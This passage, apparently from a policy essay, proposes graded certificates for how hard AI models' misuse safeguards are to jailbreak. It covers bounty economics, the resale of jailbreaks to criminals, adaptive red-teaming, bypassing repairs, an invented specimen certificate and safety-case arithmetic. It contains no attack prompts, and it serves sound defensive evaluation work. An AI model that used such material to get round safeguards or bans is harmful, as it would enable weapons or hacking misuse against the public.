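A bug bounty, here a reward for finding a jailbreak, seems to avoid the need for a formula because people decide for themselves whether the work is worth the money. Schechter's standing reward was based on this idea, with an unclaimed reward taken as a sign that the next flaw would cost more to find than the reward is worth.

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each advertised rewards of up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of safeguards against biological and similar weapons. In mid-2026 Anthropic opened another programme, for jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with hacking, but didn't state the reward amounts in its announcement.

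An unclaimed $25,000 reward can be evidence of a minimum attack cost well below $25,000. Suppose only the first successful team gets paid, and a team thinks it has a one-in-five chance of being first. The reward is then worth $5,000 to that team. Its members value their time at $100 an hour, so they will stop, or never start, if they expect to need more than 50 hours. The unclaimed reward would then be evidence for a minimum cost of about $5,000, and only for teams that knew about the offer and had the right skills. Others may do better, as the experts who broke Anthropic's classifiers from outside its reward programme suggest.

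A reward that somebody claims sets a maximum on the cost of finding the jailbreak, because at least one person was willing to find it for that price. The real cost may have been far lower, since somebody who spends $330 on an automated search could still collect $25,000. The maximum may also be too low for a criminal, who risks a ban or arrest, while participants in an official programme have permission to attack. Some participants work partly for the challenge or the reputation, and would have charged more if money were all they got.

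FAR.AI says its dollar figures measure how hard a jailbreak is to find, "not a price anyone would pay on a market". A market price would depend on what buyers could do with the jailbreak and how long they expected it to keep working.

Copying also weakens Schechter's argument that a finder would earn more from the reward than from selling to a criminal. A finder can collect the reward only once but can sell the same jailbreak many times. Selling it to 1,000 buyers at $50 each would bring in $50,000, twice the $25,000 reward. The finder would have to sell quickly, though, because any buyer could pass a copy to the developer.

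## What would a jailbreak tier have to state to stay informative?

A single dollar figure combines the attacker's skill, methods and budget, and a change in any of them can move a model to a different tier. A better certificate would report them separately, as LPS 1175 does for doors by listing both tools and minutes. It would also describe the exact product and expire early, because AI models change much faster than doors.

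### Describing the attacker

A certificate needs a separate entry for the testers' skill because skill greatly affects the results. Using the same techniques as random search, FAR.AI's expert found universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 twelve times as often. The entry should say how experienced the testers were and what they knew about the safeguards.

A jailbreak tier should state the attack budget in hours and attempts as well as dollars, so that readers can recalculate the cost when prices change. Testers should log their hours as they work. Cunningham and colleagues relied on red-teamers' own reports of how long each jailbreak took to develop, and those reports may be quite inaccurate.

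Account bans need a separate measurement, since testers often work with accounts that the developer has agreed not to ban. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) suggests letting red-teamers keep their accounts, but having the developer tell them whenever it would have banned them and add time to their total. A different team works out how much to add by trying to get replacement accounts past the identity checks.

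### Fixed and adaptive tests

The success rate of CAISI's hijacking attacks rose from 11% to 81% once experts designed them for the model. A certificate therefore needs to report results from both a fixed test, which is the same for every model, and an adaptive test, which uses attacks designed for the model being certified.

The people who run the adaptive test should be new to the model. In Clymer and colleagues' proposal, the developer may not train its safeguards on the red team's attacks, except through the routine patching that would follow any discovered jailbreak. Otherwise the safeguards could become good at stopping those particular testers. Outside testers also bring different methods, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes as a way to check a developer's conclusions.

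The fixed test also needs some protection against models being trained on it. MLCommons keeps a hidden set of requests for its official safety grades, but its draft jailbreak benchmark used requests from the practice set (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025, *AILuminate Security*).

If testers find no jailbreak, a reader needs to know whether they would have found one in a weaker model. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows how to calculate how much evidence a failed attack provides. Suppose a team breaks 90% of poorly protected models and 10% of well-protected ones. If it fails to break a new model, the odds that the model is well protected are multiplied by 9. If the team instead breaks 85% of well-protected models, the same failure multiplies the odds by only 1.5. A certificate should therefore report how the same testers did against two reference models,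 one weak and one strong.

Kaur's method also shows how much a clean result on a fixed test can establish. If none of 520 requests produces a harmful answer, the odds that the true rate is 0.5% rather than 1% rise about 14-fold. But the odds that it is 0.05% rather than 0.1% rise only 1.3-fold, so a test of this size provides very little evidence about rare failures.

### Describing the product

Grok 4.5 resisted every combination in biology and failed in the other four domains, so each domain needs its own tier. A tier also has to specify the safeguards as well as the model, because Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 share an underlying model but have different safeguards. GovAI recommends a separate report for each major way a developer offers a model. It also recommends that developers publish how often their safeguards block harmless requests, which would expose a system that earns a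 high tier by refusing nearly everything.

Timm and colleagues write that models are generally harder to jailbreak when they reason for longer before answering. They ran most models at or near the highest reasoning setting, so a customer who chooses a cheaper setting may get less protection than the grade suggests.

*Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it* (Zorz, 2026) points out that buyers can learn from a certificate which version and configuration somebody evaluated, but not whether the product is secure today. Three months seems a sensible limit on how long a jailbreak tier stays valid. It should end sooner if somebody discovers a new kind of attack or if the developer changes the model or its filters, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology classifier within weeks of launch. The UK's AI Security Institute counts new ways around safeguards among the outside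 developments that affect when it tests.

The certificate should include how long a jailbreak takes to repair, because that limits how many people can copy and use it. Testers can measure this by reporting each jailbreak they find and noting when it stops working. They should then try to bypass the repair, since a developer can easily block one exact wording.

### A specimen certificate

Every name, number and date in this certificate is invented.

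| Entry | Invented example |
|---|---|
| **Tier** | **3 of 4 for chemical weapons** (100 to 999 expert hours to find a universal jailbreak, not counting bans) |
| Product | Example Model 2.1, public interface, highest reasoning setting |
| Safeguards | Refusal training, filter version 8, account bans |
| Testers | Two separate teams of experts, new to this model, with no inside information |
| Methods allowed | Anything possible with public access, including automated search |
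| Budget | Per team: 200 logged hours, 150,000 attempts and $10,000 in fees |
| Fixed test | 1,500 combinations of known techniques, no universal jailbreaks |
| Adaptive test | Team A: universal jailbreak after 130 hours. Team B: none in 200 hours |
| Team A's progress | Answers to 3 of 60 harmful requests after 10 hours, 14 after 50 and 47 after 130 |
| Reference models | Both teams broke the weak one within 5 hours. Neither broke the strong one in 200 |
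| Effect of bans | About 70 extra hours for Team A |
| Repeating the jailbreak | 10 minutes with Team A's instructions |
| Harmless requests blocked | 50 of 5,000 (1%) |
| Repair | 9 days, with filter version 8. Team A got round it after another 45 hours |
| Valid | 1 February to 30 April 2027, or until the model or filters change |

A reader can conclude that experts starting from nothing could break the repaired model in 175 hours (130 plus 45), or about 245 if the developer bans accounts. Those figures are upper limits, and a different team might be much quicker. The reader can also conclude that Example Model is harder to break than the weak reference model, and that someone who copies a known technique from the internet will probably fail.

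Some attackers need less than the certificate's 100 hours. Team A had three answers after ten hours, which may be enough for somebody with only a few questions. A person who gets hold of a working jailbreak needs ten minutes. The certificate doesn't cover biology, hacking, or attackers with inside information.

The tier is also uncertain, because the teams found just one jailbreak in 330 hours of work. If every hour of searching has the same chance of success, the average time to find one could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 hours to more than 10,000, which covers Tiers 2, 3 and 4. More teams would narrow the range.

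This is a good reason to make the tiers wide, because differences between narrow tiers would mostly reflect chance. Under the same assumption, if testers break each of two models twice, a tenfold difference in average time is only just large enough to distinguish from chance. To detect a twofold difference, they would need to break each model about 17 times.

### A minimum standard or a standing bounty

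A pass-or-fail test such as FAR.AI's Minimal Standard is much cheaper than this certificate, and anyone with the same tools can repeat it. But it can't show which of two passing models is more robust, and a developer who improves a model that has already passed gets the same result. It would work well as an entry requirement for the certificate, so that experts don't spend 200 hours on a model that published techniques can break.

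A standing public bounty never goes out of date, but an unclaimed reward may only mean that few skilled people tried. A bounty would be most useful as an alarm, with a successful claim suspending the certificate until the testers re-examine the model. In Clymer and colleagues' example, a hypothetical developer also buys jailbreaks on black markets if the price falls to what an inexperienced attacker might pay.

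### A safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* asks developers to build one in five steps. Developers state what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers they have in mind, describe the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and explain why the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The institute wants third parties to gather or check some of the evidence.

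Clymer and colleagues show how red-teaming results could feed into such an argument. Their example covers novices with less than $30,000 who need help over several weeks. The red team produces a curve like the progress entry in the specimen, showing how many harmful requests it gets answered as the hours pass. The developer then uses the curve to estimate how much the safeguards slow an attacker down:

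*p*<sub>protected</sub>(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*<sub>unprotected</sub>(*r*/*Q*)

Here *p*(*t*) is the attacker's chance of success after time *t*, *r* is the number of requests the attacker has had answered, *Q* is the number an unprotected model would answer per day, and *E*(*r*) is the extra time spent getting round the safeguards.

Suppose an attacker needs 100 answers and could get them from an unprotected model in ten days, at ten a day. If getting round the safeguards takes another 40 days, the attacker needs 50 days to reach the same chance of success. If experts estimate that 40% of such attackers would keep going for ten days but only 5% for 50, the safeguards would stop seven out of eight of the attackers who would otherwise have kept going long enough.

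To estimate the yearly harm, the developer multiplies the number of attempts by the average chance of success and the damage each success would cause. The developer then subtracts the harm expected if the model didn't exist to get the model's contribution, which has to stay below a set limit.

The calculation also shows how quickly a developer has to respond. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made all the safeguards useless. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to pass the limit, because attackers still needed time to use the answers. A developer that repairs the model or restricts access within one month would be quick enough in that case, but far too slow for an attack that takes only days to carry out.

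A government deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release needs this kind of estimate more than a tier. But the result depends on guesses about how many attackers there are and how long they persist, and Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Outsiders can check a red team's logged hours much more easily than those guesses. The two approaches work well together if independent testers measure the curve and the developer must use it in the safety case. Clymer and colleagues describe a safety case as "an ongoing process rather than a one-time certification", and an expiring tier would give it fresh evidence.

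### Objections

**Nobody can repeat an adaptive test exactly.** A second team will have different ideas, and the first team can't forget what it learned. Kaur cites earlier work that found attack success rates rarely meet the conditions for a valid comparison between systems. The fixed test can at least be repeated, and Goel and colleagues list records that would let an auditor check it, including the test configuration and a log of every request and answer. For the adaptive part, testers can give several teams the same models in the same month and publish how much the results vary. This would tell people choosing between models how rough the comparison is.

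**Public tiers could lead attackers to the weakest models.** They would save some time for attackers who are willing to switch models, but probably not much, because an attacker can find out that a model is weak by trying published techniques for an afternoon. Testers can reduce the risk by giving developers time to make repairs before publication and by withholding the methods. FAR.AI sent developers an unredacted report in advance and offers it to governments and established researchers on request. The objection is more serious when a developer refuses to fix anything, because its customers need the warning but publishing it would also help attackers.

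Large developers could afford expert testing, but small ones couldn't and would have to rely on the minimum standard. At $150 an hour, the 400 hours budgeted in the specimen would cost $60,000, and fees would add $20,000. Testing five domains four times a year would then cost $1.6 million, which is about 0.3% of revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million a year. Even with five times as many teams, the cost would be less than 2%. A shortage of skilled people may be a bigger obstacle than money, particularly if testers have to be new to each model.

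**Buyers want a simple label.** Few of them will read 15 entries, and even a crude label can help them. In Reid's trial, every Gold lock outlasted the ungraded ones. The tier should therefore come first, with the details underneath for insurers and specialists. Similar reporting standards already exist for other AI tests. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts to draw up STREAM, which sets out what developers should disclose about tests of models' dangerous chemical and biological abilities. The label still needs to include its unit, as in "Tier 3: 100 to 999 expert hours", which is nearly as short as "Gold" and which later testers can prove wrong.

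### Who could require a certificate?

No current US state law seems to require a jailbreak tier, but Illinois comes closest. From January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that California and New York have no such requirement. The Illinois attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

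The auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's safety requirements, which include following its own published safety framework, but doesn't have to attack the model. A developer with weak safeguards could pass if it had promised very little. But if its framework promised an independent jailbreak test before every release, the auditor would have to check that the test took place. A developer could bind itself to a tier this way, and a customer or insurer could ask it to.

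The law also addresses part of the conflict of interest that Drimer and colleagues found in payment terminals. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

Businesses can already buy a certificate for AI agents from AIUC, a startup that combines certification with insurance. According to Sensiba, an audit firm that sells the audits, an accredited auditor reviews the agent's code, settings and logs, and the agent is then tested with thousands of adversarial prompts. The Cloud Security Alliance says the standard covers safeguards against jailbreaks. BriefGlance's *AI Gets a Safety Net* quotes AIUC's chief executive as saying that leading insurers offer AI cover to companies that earn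 the certificate. AIUC updates the standard every quarter, and the article reports that the certificate requires new adversarial tests just as often. Quarterly testing is about right for a jailbreak tier, but the certificate seems to be pass or fail, and the number of prompts doesn't show the cost of an attack unless someone also reports how hard it was to write the ones that worked.

The British standards body BSI carries out part of the audit for AIUC's certificate. It has also launched its own AI schemes, including one for language model performance (Singal, 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*). Commercial bodies could therefore offer a jailbreak tier without waiting for a new law.

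Government institutes have the most experienced testers, but developers can refuse them access. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cited reports in September that the UK AI Security Institute would not get access to the two companies' new models. If a certificate depends on voluntary access, a developer could withhold a model it expects to do badly. The institute may also not want to issue certificates. According to techUK (2024), in its early days it did not intend its evaluations to be stamps of "safe" or "unsafe", and it kept its methods confidential to prevent manipulation.

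### Testing the tiers themselves

Nobody seems to have checked whether Gold bicycle locks prevent more thefts than Silver ones, but researchers could run the equivalent study for AI models. Testers would record a tier for each model and domain before release. Researchers would then measure how long somebody outside the laboratory takes to find a universal jailbreak in that domain. If the tiers work, models in higher tiers should take longer to jailbreak.

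The researchers would need to decide in advance what counts as a jailbreak. The disputed Fable 5 jailbreak would count under a loose definition but not under one that required it to be universal. A shared severity scale would help, and *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported in November that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had proposed one. Someone independent would also have to confirm each jailbreak. The government process that CNAS proposes would provide most of the data, because it would also test each jailbreak on other companies' models.

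Popular models attract more attackers, so a well-protected model could be jailbroken sooner than an obscure one with weak safeguards. Offering the same public reward for every model would even out some of the attention. Publishing the tiers at the start could also distort the result by drawing attackers to low-tier models. The researchers could keep the tiers sealed until the end, while still reporting every jailbreak to the developer to fix. They would never learn about jailbreaks that criminals kept secret, and would have to count models that nobody had publicly broken as unfinished cases rather than successes.

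The study would be feasible but slow. With equal numbers of models in two tiers, researchers would need about 26 confirmed jailbreaks for an 80% chance of detecting that the lower tier breaks three times as fast. They would need about 65 if it breaks only twice as fast. The real numbers would be higher because models from one developer often share safeguards.

The tiers would also have to predict jailbreaks better than simpler measures do. In Reid's trial, a lock's price predicted how long it would last better than its grade did. If the developer's name or a cheap fixed test predicted jailbreaks as well as 400 hours of expert work, buyers would not need to pay for that work.
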